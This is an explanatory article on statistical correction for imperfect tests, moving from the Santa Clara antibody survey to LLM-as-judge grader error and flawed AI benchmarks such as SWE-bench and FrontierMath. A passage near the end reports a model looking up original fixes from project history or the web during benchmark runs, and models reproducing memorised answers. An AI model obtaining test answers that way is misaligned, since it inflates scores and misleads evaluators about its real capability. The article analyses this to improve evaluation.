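In April 2020, a team led by researchers at Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies against the new coronavirus, and 50 of them (1.5%) tested positive. Antibodies stay in the blood after an infection, so the survey could find people who had caught the virus but had never been diagnosed. Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) concluded in *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* that 48,000 to 81,000 of the county's 1.9 million residents had been infected, 50 to 85 times the 956 confirmed cases. But the team knew the test's false-positive rate so imprecisely that all 50 positive results could have been false.

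The number of infections mattered because the fatality rate is deaths divided by infections. Bendavid and colleagues put the rate at 0.12% to 0.2%. Estimates from areas with outbreaks had ranged from 0.5% to 1%, according to *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020). If the survey was right, the virus was several times less deadly than people thought, and governments were then deciding how long to keep their lockdowns.

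### Counting false positives

A test's sensitivity is the share of people with antibodies who test positive, and its specificity is the share of people without antibodies who test negative. Suppose 100 people in a town of 10,000 have antibodies, and everyone takes a test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.5%. Of the 100 people with antibodies, 80 test positive. Of the other 9,900, 0.5% test positive by mistake, which is about 50 people, so about 38% of the 130 or so positive results are false. If half the town had antibodies, there would be 4,000 true positives and only 25 false ones.

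To estimate the specificity, the manufacturer had tested 371 blood samples collected before the epidemic, and 369 were negative. The Stanford team tested another 30 such samples, and all were negative. Those 30 alone would have shown little, since the rule of three gives an upper limit of 10% on the false-positive rate. Combined, the two sets had 2 false positives in 401 samples, a rate of 0.5%. At this rate, 3,330 people without antibodies would produce about 17 false positives, so most of the 50 positive results would be real.

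But two false positives are too few to estimate the rate well. Bendavid and colleagues gave a 95% confidence interval of 98.3% to 99.9% for the specificity. At 98.3%, the false-positive rate is 1.7%, and 3,330 people without antibodies would produce 57 positive results, more than the survey found. The manufacturer's samples alone were consistent with a false-positive rate as high as 1.9%.

A false-positive rate of 1.5% could have produced all the survey's positive results even if no participant had been infected. At that rate, 401 samples would contain six false positives on average, but two or fewer about 6% of the time.

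### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If we know the sensitivity and specificity, we can work back from the share of positive tests to the share of people with antibodies. Let π be the share with antibodies, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. True positives make up π × Se of all the people tested, and false positives make up (1 − π)(1 − Sp). The share who test positive is therefore

p = π × Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp) = π(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp).

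Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. People who evaluate AI systems also use it to correct pass rates from automated graders. The numerator subtracts the false positives that would occur if nobody had antibodies. The denominator is the difference between the positive rates of people with and without antibodies, and dividing by it corrects for the cases the test misses. If the two rates were equal, the denominator would be zero, and the test could not be used to estimate π.

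In the survey's first validation data, the test detected 103 of 122 samples known to be positive, a sensitivity of 84.4%. The table shows the corrected results for Santa Clara, then for a place where 20% test positive, using the estimated specificity and both ends of its confidence interval.

| Specificity | False positives among 3,330 people without antibodies | Corrected share if 1.5% test positive | Corrected share if 20% test positive |
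|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 3 | 1.7% | 23.6% |
| 99.5% | 17 | 1.2% | 23.2% |
| 98.3% | 57 | −0.2% | 22.1% |

A negative share is impossible. The −0.2% means that the assumed false-positive rate would have produced more positive tests than the survey found, so the best estimate is zero. The error in the specificity alone therefore allows anything from no infections to about 32,000 in Santa Clara.

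Sensitivity matters much less when few people have antibodies, because there are few cases to miss. If it were 70% instead of 84.4%, the middle estimate for Santa Clara would rise only from 1.2% to 1.4%.

### The same test in New York

New York City had a far larger outbreak that spring. *COVID-19 Serological Tests*, a review of antibody tests, gives an estimate that 19.9% of the city's population had antibodies, while 2.1% were confirmed cases as of 2 May 2020. If 20% of the participants in New York's separate survey had tested positive on the Santa Clara test, the corrected share would lie between 22.1% and 23.6%, depending on the specificity. Infections would then outnumber confirmed cases by a factor of 10.5 to 11.2, so uncertainty about the specificity would not change the conclusion that the city had missed most of its infections.

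The uncertainty about specificity shifts the estimate by 1.5 percentage points in New York and 1.9 points in Santa Clara. It matters in Santa Clara because the estimate there is only 1.2%. Sensitivity would be the larger concern in New York. Lowering it to 70% would raise the estimate from 23% to 28%, but this would strengthen the conclusion that many infections had gone undetected.

### How the first version lost the uncertainty

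Bendavid and colleagues corrected for false positives, yet the lowest limit they reported for the share of residents with antibodies was 1.8%. One reason is that they weighted the results first. Their sample had too many women and too few Hispanic and Asian residents, so they gave more weight to people from underrepresented groups and postcodes, which raised the share of positive tests from 1.5% to 2.8%. They then subtracted the false positives from this higher figure, so a false positive rate of 0.5% or even 1.7% looked small by comparison.

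Weighting did not add any positive tests, though. If all 50 were false, several could have fallen by chance in groups with large weights. After Bendavid and colleagues allowed for similar results within households, the confidence interval for the weighted share was 1.45% to 4.16%, which includes a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

The other reason is a mistake in the error calculation. Bendavid and colleagues used the delta method, which adds the variances of the three inputs (the share of positive tests, the sensitivity and the specificity), each weighted by how strongly it affects the result. Their worked example, with the manufacturer's data, gives a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. One gets that figure only by dividing all three variances by 3,330, the size of the survey. But the specificity came from 371 samples and the sensitivity from 85. With those divisors, the standard error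 is about 0.5 points. The published calculation is equivalent to assuming that the test had been validated on nine times as many negative samples.

Even when applied correctly, the delta method can mislead here because it describes how the result changes close to the best estimate. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) calculated the probability of each possible share, given the survey and validation data, and found a second peak at zero, which the delta method can miss.

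### More validation samples

The Stanford team published a revised version in late April. It used 13 sets of negative samples, and the test had correctly classified 3,308 of the 3,324 samples. The specificity was still 99.5%, but its confidence interval was now only 99.2% to 99.7%. If the false-positive rate were 1.5%, about 50 of these samples should have tested positive, but only 16 did. The team also replaced the delta method with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the result for each one. Without the demographic weights, the team estimated that 1.2% of people had antibodies, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8%. With the weights, the estimate was 2.8%, with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%.

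The validation data also contained errors. The team had learned that the manufacturer's 371 samples contained three false positives, not two. The additional false positive would have reduced the original unweighted estimate from 1.2% to 0.9%. Three of the 13 sets also came from people who gave blood after the epidemic had begun, so some of the six apparent false positives in them may have been real infections. Excluding these sets would raise the specificity slightly, to 99.6%.

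Pooling the 13 sets assumes that the test had the same specificity in all of them and in the survey. *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (Gelman, 2020) lists the individual counts, which make this doubtful. The largest set had no false positives among 1,102 samples, where the pooled rate predicts five. Four smaller sets had 11 among 341 samples, or 3.2%, where the pooled rate predicts fewer than two. Gelman and Carpenter report that the statistician William Fithian tested the assumption formally and found the data incompatible with a constant specificity.

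Specificity might vary for ordinary reasons. Antibodies against other viruses can trigger some tests, and people in different places have had different infections. Laboratories may also handle blood differently or disagree about whether a faint line on the test counts as positive. The survey used whole blood from finger pricks, but the Stanford laboratory had checked the test's sensitivity with serum, the liquid left after blood clots.

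If specificity varies between sets, 3,324 samples are much less informative than they seem. Eisenhart's rule for readings taken on different days applies here, because testing more samples within a set does not reduce the variation between sets. The test's specificity in the survey may also differ from the average across sets, so even a perfect estimate of that average would leave some doubt about the survey.

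### Gelman and Carpenter's reanalysis

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Bob Carpenter estimated the share of people with antibodies together with the test's sensitivity and specificity. They considered all combinations of the three values and gave more weight to those that fit both the survey and the validation counts. A combination with hardly any infections and a specificity of 98.5% fits the original data reasonably well, so it contributes to the result. From those data, without demographic weights, they found a 95% credible interval of 0% to 1.8% for the share with antibodies.

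For the revised data, Gelman first pooled the validation sets as the Stanford team had done, and got an interval of 0.7% to 1.9%, almost identical to the team's. So using a Bayesian model instead of a bootstrap made little difference, but assuming that specificity and sensitivity were constant across the validation sets did matter.

Gelman and Carpenter replaced that assumption with a hierarchical model, in which each set has its own specificity or sensitivity, drawn from a common distribution. They treated the survey as one more draw from that distribution. With few restrictions on how much the values could vary, the interval went from 0% to 16%. Since only 1.5% tested positive, the upper end would be possible if the test had missed nine in ten infections, and the three available sets of positive samples were too few for the model to rule this out. They considered such a low sensitivity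 unrealistic and restricted the variation, which gave an interval of 0.1% to 2.1%.

An interval of 0.1% to 2.1% corresponds to roughly 2,000 to 41,000 infections, or between 2 and 43 times the confirmed cases. The interval depends on a judgment about how much such tests vary, and Gelman's earlier analysis, with a slightly different restriction, gave 0.3% to 2.4%. But pooling assumes that the variation is exactly zero, which is also a judgment.

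The survey did give a useful upper limit. If every positive result was real, the share of positive tests was at the top of its confidence interval (1.97%), and the test found only half of all infections (the lowest sensitivity consistent with the Stanford laboratory's samples), then 3.9% of people like the participants would have had antibodies. A Johns Hopkins review, *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, likewise accepted that the share was probably below 5%, but not that infections were 50 to 85 times the confirmed cases.

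### The Stanford team's defence

The Stanford team argued that zero infections was never a realistic possibility, since the county had about 1,000 confirmed cases, and Gelman and Carpenter agreed. The dispute was about how many infections there were for each confirmed case, which earlier estimates had put at one to six. Six infections per confirmed case would mean that 0.3% of the county had caught the virus. About 10 participants would then have had antibodies, and 8 of them would have tested positive. The other 42 positive results would require a false-positive rate of 1.3%, which was consistent with the original validation data.

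The team also pointed out that participants who had recently had a cough and fever tested positive more often, by 2.7 percentage points. False positives should not depend on symptoms, unless antibodies against another respiratory virus cause them, so this difference is evidence that some of the positives were true. But only about 100 participants had these symptoms, so the difference amounts to about three people.

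The team made another mistake when it argued that zero infections would also require a sensitivity of 100%. If nobody has antibodies, there are no cases to miss, so the sensitivity makes no difference.

Bendavid and colleagues warned in the first version that a specificity below 97.9% would reduce their estimate to less than 1%, with an interval that included zero. They also published enough detail for others to find the problems, and they collected more validation data within days. The peer-reviewed version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), concludes more cautiously that the disease was "likely more widespread" than the number of cases indicated. New York's results make that conclusion plausible, but they do not show how large the difference was in Santa Clara.

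Retesting the 50 positive samples with a different kind of test, as Gelman and Carpenter recommend for such surveys, would have been a cheap way to learn more. If all 50 were false positives, and the second test had a 1% false-positive rate with errors unrelated to the first test's, probably at most one would have tested positive again.

### Who volunteered

Even a perfect test would have measured only the share of participants with antibodies. The team recruited them through Facebook advertisements when coronavirus tests were hard to get. People who suspected they had had the virus were therefore probably more likely to take part, as the Petrie-Flom Center (2020) at Harvard pointed out. If infected people were twice as likely to volunteer as others, the share in the sample would be about twice the share in the county. The Rogan–Gladen correction cannot remove this error, because the extra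 positive results are true positives.

The Stanford team estimated that even a threefold overrepresentation of people with a cough and fever would account for only two to four of the positive results. That calculation leaves out people who volunteered for other reasons, such as contact with someone who was ill. Some biases may have worked in the opposite direction, since healthy people with free time and a car found it easier to attend.

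*SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports results from people who had not volunteered for an antibody survey. In early April 2020, 1 of 1,000 blood donors in the San Francisco Bay Area (0.1%) had antibodies, as did 1 of 387 patients hospitalized for non-respiratory conditions (0.26%). Both shares are well below the Stanford estimates. However, people who feel ill don't usually give blood, so infection may have been less common among the donors than in the general population.

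## Automated graders in AI evaluations

AI evaluations produce more answers than people can read, so evaluators often have a second language model decide whether each answer is correct, or whether it is harmful. Like the antibody test in Santa Clara, such a grader produces both false positives and false negatives.

Simpler programs grade by fixed rules, which work badly on free text. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, gives the example of a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when the question asks for the capital of France. The rule also accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is", and it does so every time, so repeating the test would never reveal the fault. Caban also cites a study that measured how well graders agreed with human annotators using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. A search for expected words scored 0.05 and the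 language model GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57, compared with 0.84 between two people.

### A reported rate of 4% and one of 60%

Suppose a grader flags 3% of harmless answers and 90% of harmful ones. It flags 80 of an AI system's 2,000 answers, so the evaluator reports a harmful-answer rate of 4%. But 3% of the nearly 2,000 harmless answers is about 59, so about three quarters of the flags are false. The Rogan–Gladen correction estimates the true rate as (4 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 1.1%.

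If the grader flags 1,200 answers instead, the reported rate is 60%, and only about 21 flags are false. The corrected rate is 57/87, or 65.5%. With these error rates, the grader overstates true rates below 23% and understates those above 23%, where missed answers outnumber false flags.

The 3% false-positive rate is itself an estimate. If it comes from 300 harmless answers, of which the grader flagged 9, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%. At 1.6%, the reported 4% corresponds to a true rate of 2.7%. At 5.6%, false flags alone would exceed 4%, so the best estimate is zero. The evaluator therefore can't tell from a reported 4% whether the system gives any harmful answers. The result does suggest that harmful answers are rare, but that depends on the grader's sensitivity. If the grader caught only half of them, the 2.7% would become 5%.

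Under the same uncertainty, the other estimate ranges only from 64.5% to 66.1%. The grader would have to flag more than half of all harmless answers to produce a reported rate of 60% for a system whose true rate is below 10%.

### Calibrating the grader

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for estimating the grader's error rates and accounting for their uncertainty in the result. People label a calibration set of answers, and the grader grades the same answers. The evaluator estimates the grader's sensitivity (Se) from the answers people labeled harmful and its specificity (Sp) from those they labeled harmless, then uses both in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

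The confidence interval has to include sampling error from the test answers and from the calibration set. Let p be the reported rate, π the corrected rate and n the number of test answers, and let the calibration set contain m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful answers. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The first term comes from the test, the second from the estimated specificity and the third from the estimated sensitivity. Suppose the calibration set contains the 300 harmless answers above and 100 harmful ones, of which the grader caught 90. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues use, the interval is 0% to 3.4% for the reported 4%, and 61% to 72% for the reported 60%. The second interval is three times as wide but is still enough to conclude that the rate is high, whereas the first does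 not rule out a rate of zero.

In the first case, a hundred times as many test answers would reduce the upper end only from 3.4% to 3.1%, because over 80% of the variance comes from the 300 harmless calibration answers. In the second case, about three quarters of the variance comes from the 100 harmful calibration answers. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small pilot sample and then collecting more of whichever kind of answer contributes more uncertainty.

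In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled. A second test used data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. For six models, the intervals contained the model's win rate among human voters in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. An interval from 45% to 65%, for example, would not show whether people preferred a model to its opponents.

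### Getting more from the same human labels

The simple correction gives wide intervals partly because it divides by Se + Sp − 1. If a grader's sensitivity (Se) is 90% and its specificity (Sp) is 70%, the divisor is 0.6, so every sampling error grows by two thirds. The intervals are also wide because the correction uses the human labels only to estimate the grader's error rates. If people labelled a random sample of the test answers, the share they found harmful is itself an estimate of the true rate, which the correction ignores.

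*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with estimators that use this information. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the reported rate and subtracts the amount by which the grader overstated the rate in the labelled sample. A variant called PPI++ takes the rate that people found in the sample and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the grader's rate on the remaining answers and its rate on the sample. If λ is 0, the grader has no influence, and if λ is 1, the result is ordinary PPI. A third estimator replaces each of the grader's verdicts with the share of sampled answers given that verdict that people labelled harmful, then averages these shares. For yes-or-no labels, it is as precise in large samples as PPI++ with the best λ.

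The table applies their variance formulas to the grader above, assuming that people label a random 400 of a very large number of test answers. It gives the half-width of the 95% interval in percentage points.

| Estimator | True rate 1.1% | True rate 65.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| PPI | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.9 | 2.5 |

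The figures for 1.1% are rough because a sample of 400 would contain only about five harmful answers. Still, when harmful answers are rare, ignoring the grader would be better than using the simple correction. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI has smaller variance than the correction in large samples. In their simulations, PPI and the third estimator also had less bias and narrower intervals across a wide range of settings.

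These gains require the labelled answers to be a random sample of the test answers. A safety team may add harmful answers to its calibration set because a random sample contains too few to measure the grader's sensitivity. With the earlier set of 300 harmless and 100 harmful answers, PPI would change the reported 4% to 4.3%, while the simple correction would still give the true rate of 1.1%. As Lee and colleagues point out, the simple correction only requires the grader's two error rates to be the same in the calibration and test sets; the share of harmful answers can differ.

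Even then, a grader may not save any human work. Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena gave a more precise result than using the same human labels directly. To improve on those labels, a grader needs sensitivity and specificity above about 85% even in the most favourable case, where the two are equal and the true rate is 50%. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

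Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared calibrating an automated grader with checking answers directly, using eight models that graded each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On text questions, calibrating the grader took fewer human labels than direct checking in only 6 of the 56 pairings, even under idealised assumptions. On questions with images, it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a grader that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well.

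### Error rates on another system's answers

An evaluator who calibrates a grader on one system's answers usually wants to reuse it on the next system. That is safe only if the grader makes the same errors on both, and there are good reasons to doubt this for AI agents, which complete tasks by taking a series of actions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2027) cites an earlier analysis of three graders on web-browsing tasks. The graders recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest or cut-off runs. The paper does not rerun that analysis, and it notes that the results do not show that length alone caused the drop.

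Suppose calibration gave a sensitivity of Se₀ and a specificity of Sp₀, but the rates on a new agent's runs are Se and Sp. If π is the agent's true success rate, the corrected rate will be off by

[π(Se − Se₀) + (1 − π)(Sp₀ − Sp)] / (Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1),

however many runs the evaluator grades. If Se₀ is 85% and Sp₀ is 95%, but the sensitivity is only 60% on an agent that works in long runs, an agent that truly succeeds half the time gets a corrected rate of 34%. A rival with short runs and a true rate of 40% would then rank above it.

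Ameur and colleagues simulated four agents to test how severe this problem could be. They gave the simple correction the exact average error rates on the calibration runs, so calibration added no sampling error. The corrected rates were still wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time. The correction never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 simulations. Grading each run several times and taking the majority verdict would not reliably help, because if a grader usually misjudges a certain kind of run, the majority verdict will be wrong even more often.

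### Reporting a range, or checking the new system

An evaluator can estimate separate error rates for short and long runs if the calibration set includes both successes and failures of each length. If it does not, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting every success rate consistent with the data. In one of their constructed examples, the calibration set covered 80% of an agent's runs, and successful runs in that group made up 44.5% of the total. The grader's accuracy on the other 20% was unknown, so anywhere from none to all of those runs could have been successes, which put the overall success rate between 44.5% and 64.5%.

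This range shows that the agent succeeds more than 40% of the time, but not whether it succeeds more than half the time. Grading more runs would not narrow the range. The true rate was 52.5%. Applying the error rates for short runs to the long ones gave an estimate of 43.1%, which is outside the range.

Covering every kind of run takes many labels. When Ameur and colleagues divided runs into 48 kinds by length, task type and tool use, 600 calibration labels adequately covered only 21% of the new agent's runs, and 4,800 covered only 80%. They therefore prefer a random audit, in which people label some of the new agent's own runs, each chosen with a known probability.

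A statistical model first predicts the outcome of every run from the grader's verdict and the kind of run. For each audited run, the evaluator then adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by the probability that the run was audited. If the evaluator audits one run in ten, each difference counts ten times, so it also represents nine unaudited runs. On average this cancels the prediction errors, even if the model is poor. With 12% of runs audited, the average error in the simulation with 48 kinds of run was about 2 points. Estimating separate error rates from calibration data gave average errors of 19 points with 600 labels and 8 points with 4,800.

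In the full protocol, the evaluator first audits a small random sample of runs to check whether the calibration data cover the new agent. The evaluator then reports either an estimate or a range, and concentrates further audits on the runs whose outcomes are hardest to predict. If the intervals don't separate two agents, the evaluator reports a range of possible ranks for each.

The protocol also accounts for people who keep checking the result and stop when it looks decisive. When Ameur and colleagues recalculated ordinary 95% intervals after every run, up to 3,000 runs, only 53.5% of simulations had the true rate inside every interval. With confidence sequences, which use wider intervals, 99.5% did. The protocol has not yet been tried on real agents with live graders.

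In *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, Dell and Rambachan (2026) also argue for validation samples. A random validation sample permits valid conclusions even if the AI's labels are biased in an unknown way, because people measure the bias directly. Without one, the conclusions depend on assumptions about how the model behaves in different settings.

### Errors in the human labels

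All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the reviewers wrongly mark 1% of harmless answers as harmful and miss 10% of harmful ones. They would find a rate of 2.0% where the true rate is 1.1%, and 59% where it is 65.5%. These errors nearly double the low rate but leave the high one clearly high.

Choi and colleagues show that the same formula can correct for the reviewers' errors if their sensitivity and specificity are known. Estimating these requires another set of answers with more carefully established labels, for instance from a panel of experts, and the size of that set limits the precision of every estimate based on it. Correcting the grader's calibration as well requires that the grader and the reviewers err independently. If the same persuasive but wrong answers fool both, the grader will seem more accurate than it is. If the reviewers' reliability is unknown,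 one label per answer is not enough to determine the true rate. Choi and colleagues derived these results mathematically and did not measure any reviewers' error rates.

Some questions may have no reliable labels. Caban cites a study in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of AI answers about mental health. Their agreement was −0.20, worse than chance. Evaluators cannot calibrate a grader against such ratings until they define more clearly what counts as safe.

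### Do losses at three stages multiply?

Caban argues that errors in agent evaluations compound. If an evaluation loses 30% of the valid signal when it generates tasks, 20% when it simulates users and 25% when it grades the results, it retains 42% of the signal (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75), which Caban presents as an upper limit.

Multiplying the shares assumes the losses are independent. Suppose that, of 100 tasks, flawed generation spoils 30, unrealistic simulated users spoil 20 and wrong grades spoil 25. If the losses are independent, about 42 tasks remain sound. If the failures overlap as much as possible, 70 remain, and if they don't overlap at all, only 25 do. The product is therefore an upper limit only if one can rule out overlapping failures.

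The three numbers in Caban's model also aren't shares of the same thing. The first is how closely the tasks match an ideal set, the second is how well results with simulated users match those with real ones, and the third is a measure of agreement such as kappa. Kappa also depends on how common harmful answers are, so it can change even when the grader doesn't. The grader that flags 3% of harmless answers and catches 90% of harmful ones has a kappa of 0.39 if 1.1% of answers are harmful, and 0.84 if 65.5% are.

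The 42% is based on three illustrative losses, not on measurements, and Caban presents the formula as an unproven conceptual model. Caban applied it to five benchmark configurations but could not calculate a total for any of them, because the figure for grading was missing each time. The 42% would not bound the error in a score anyway, because it does not show how many points the score could be off, or in which direction.

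Caban's survey of 55 papers on evaluation has better support. Of those papers, 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. Three language models independently coded which measure, if any, each paper had used, and their codings largely matched Caban's. Because Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, the survey cannot show how common the omission is across the field.

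## AI benchmarks with faulty test items

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Even a grader that applies the rule perfectly will produce a wrong score if the items are faulty. A mathematics problem may have a wrong answer in its key. A programming task may have a test that rejects working solutions or accepts half-finished ones. A sound item also becomes useless for testing a model whose training data included the answer. Wrong keys and overly strict tests mostly lower scores, while lenient tests and memorised answers raise them. These errors are systematic, so rerunning the benchmark doesn't reduce them.

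### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a fault that someone reported and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix. It writes its own fix, which has to pass tests it cannot see. The programmers wrote many of these tests to check one particular fix, not every fix that would work.

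In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and published 500 that they considered sound, under the name SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. This raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to faulty tasks.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that followed. The company selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

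In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details missing from the task description. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so it rejects any solution that gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for additional features. One description asks for a fix to a single fault, but the tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

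The 59.4% rate does not apply to the other 362 tasks, because OpenAI audited the tasks that o3 kept failing. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the full set, so at least that share is flawed. This selection also tends to miss lenient tests, since o3 would usually have passed them.

### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the 731 public tasks. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents ran the code and tests several times, and a researcher made the final judgment, classing 200 tasks as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers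 examined each task and classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

That estimate is not an upper limit, because nobody looked more closely at the 445 tasks the filter had passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or had overly narrow tests. If we leave out the tasks OpenAI's reviewers faulted mainly for lenient tests, the reviewers' figures fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the top of that range.

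OpenAI conducted both audits, and it sells models that compete on these benchmarks. However, it had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so it was correcting its own earlier judgment. The tasks are public, so others can check its examples.

### How much a 30% share of broken tasks can hide

On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Suppose that 30% of the tasks are broken and nobody knows which. The first system solved at most 33% of the sound tasks (23.3 out of every 70), assuming it passed none of the broken ones. The last system solved at least 72% (50.3 out of every 70), assuming it passed all of the broken ones. So even in the worst case, the success rate on sound tasks more than doubled.

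More generally, if a system scores s and a share f of the tasks is broken, its success rate on the sound tasks lies between

(s − f)/(1 − f) and s/(1 − f),

with a minimum of 0% and a maximum of 100%. A difference between two scores therefore survives the worst case if it is larger than f. The rise on SWE-bench Pro was 57 points, so it would survive any share of broken tasks below 57%. If all 286 flagged tasks are broken (39%), the two limits become 38% and 68%.

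A gap of two points between rival models is about 15 tasks. If the leading model passed 15 more of the roughly 220 broken tasks than its rival, its whole lead came from them. In the worst case, a model that scores 80% solves only 71% of the sound tasks, while one that scores 78% solves them all. This is unlikely, since a test that rejects one model's working solution will often reject another's, but a much smaller difference on the broken tasks could still reverse a two-point lead. Even without broken tasks, random error on 731 tasks is about three points either way.

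Much of this uncertainty is avoidable. Anyone with a list of the broken tasks and each system's result on every task could recalculate the scores without those tasks, instead of relying on a worst-case bound. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish such results. It introduces OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One objection is that publishing the items makes it easier for models to memorise them. Evaluators could avoid this by publishing only task numbers with passes and failures, which would be enough to recalculate the scores after an audit.

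### Memorised and retrieved answers

The worst-case bound assumes that a system has solved every sound task it passes. A system that had memorised every original fix would score 100% without solving anything, and the formula would still give it a 100% success rate on sound tasks.

If 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, a system that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests could explain some of these passes, and lucky guesses a few more. A model that had seen the original fixes could also pass them because it would know which function names the tests require.

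OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified. Its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that the parameter had been added around that version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the description. This proves that they had seen those tasks, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores. On SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI found fewer and milder cases, and no model could reproduce a complete fix.

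An agent may also look up the answer during the test. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes a programming assistant. Cursor found that the model Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the fix from the project's stored history or the web in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked both sources, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen to 32% if the model had been unable to solve any of those tasks without looking up the fix, so it could usually solve them on its own. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes in this way.

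A score of 73.0% still implies that the model passed at least 61% of the sound tasks, compared with at most 33% for the first system, so retrieval does not explain the rise. But blocking access during the test does not remove what a model learned in training, and nobody has measured how much of the 73% comes from memory. Measuring this would require tasks written after the training data was collected, or tasks never published.

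### FrontierMath before and after correction

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all unpublished, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, and a program checks the answers. According to Epoch AI, reviewers who rechecked a random sample found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. If both counts used the same definition of an error, the earlier reviewers caught about one error in eight.

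The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives examples from January. The wording of one sample problem was wrong, and several models had given the correct answer to the problem as worded. In another case, the grading program was at fault. Epoch had kept the models' answers, so it could regrade them without rerunning the models.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores were "higher across the board" after the June correction and that the models' rankings were similar. The size of the change is harder to establish because the available figures come from different publications. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gives GPT-5.5 Pro a pre-correction score of 52.4% on Tiers 1–3, which contain all but the hardest problems. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, quotes a post-correction score of 87.7% from a secondary leaderboard.

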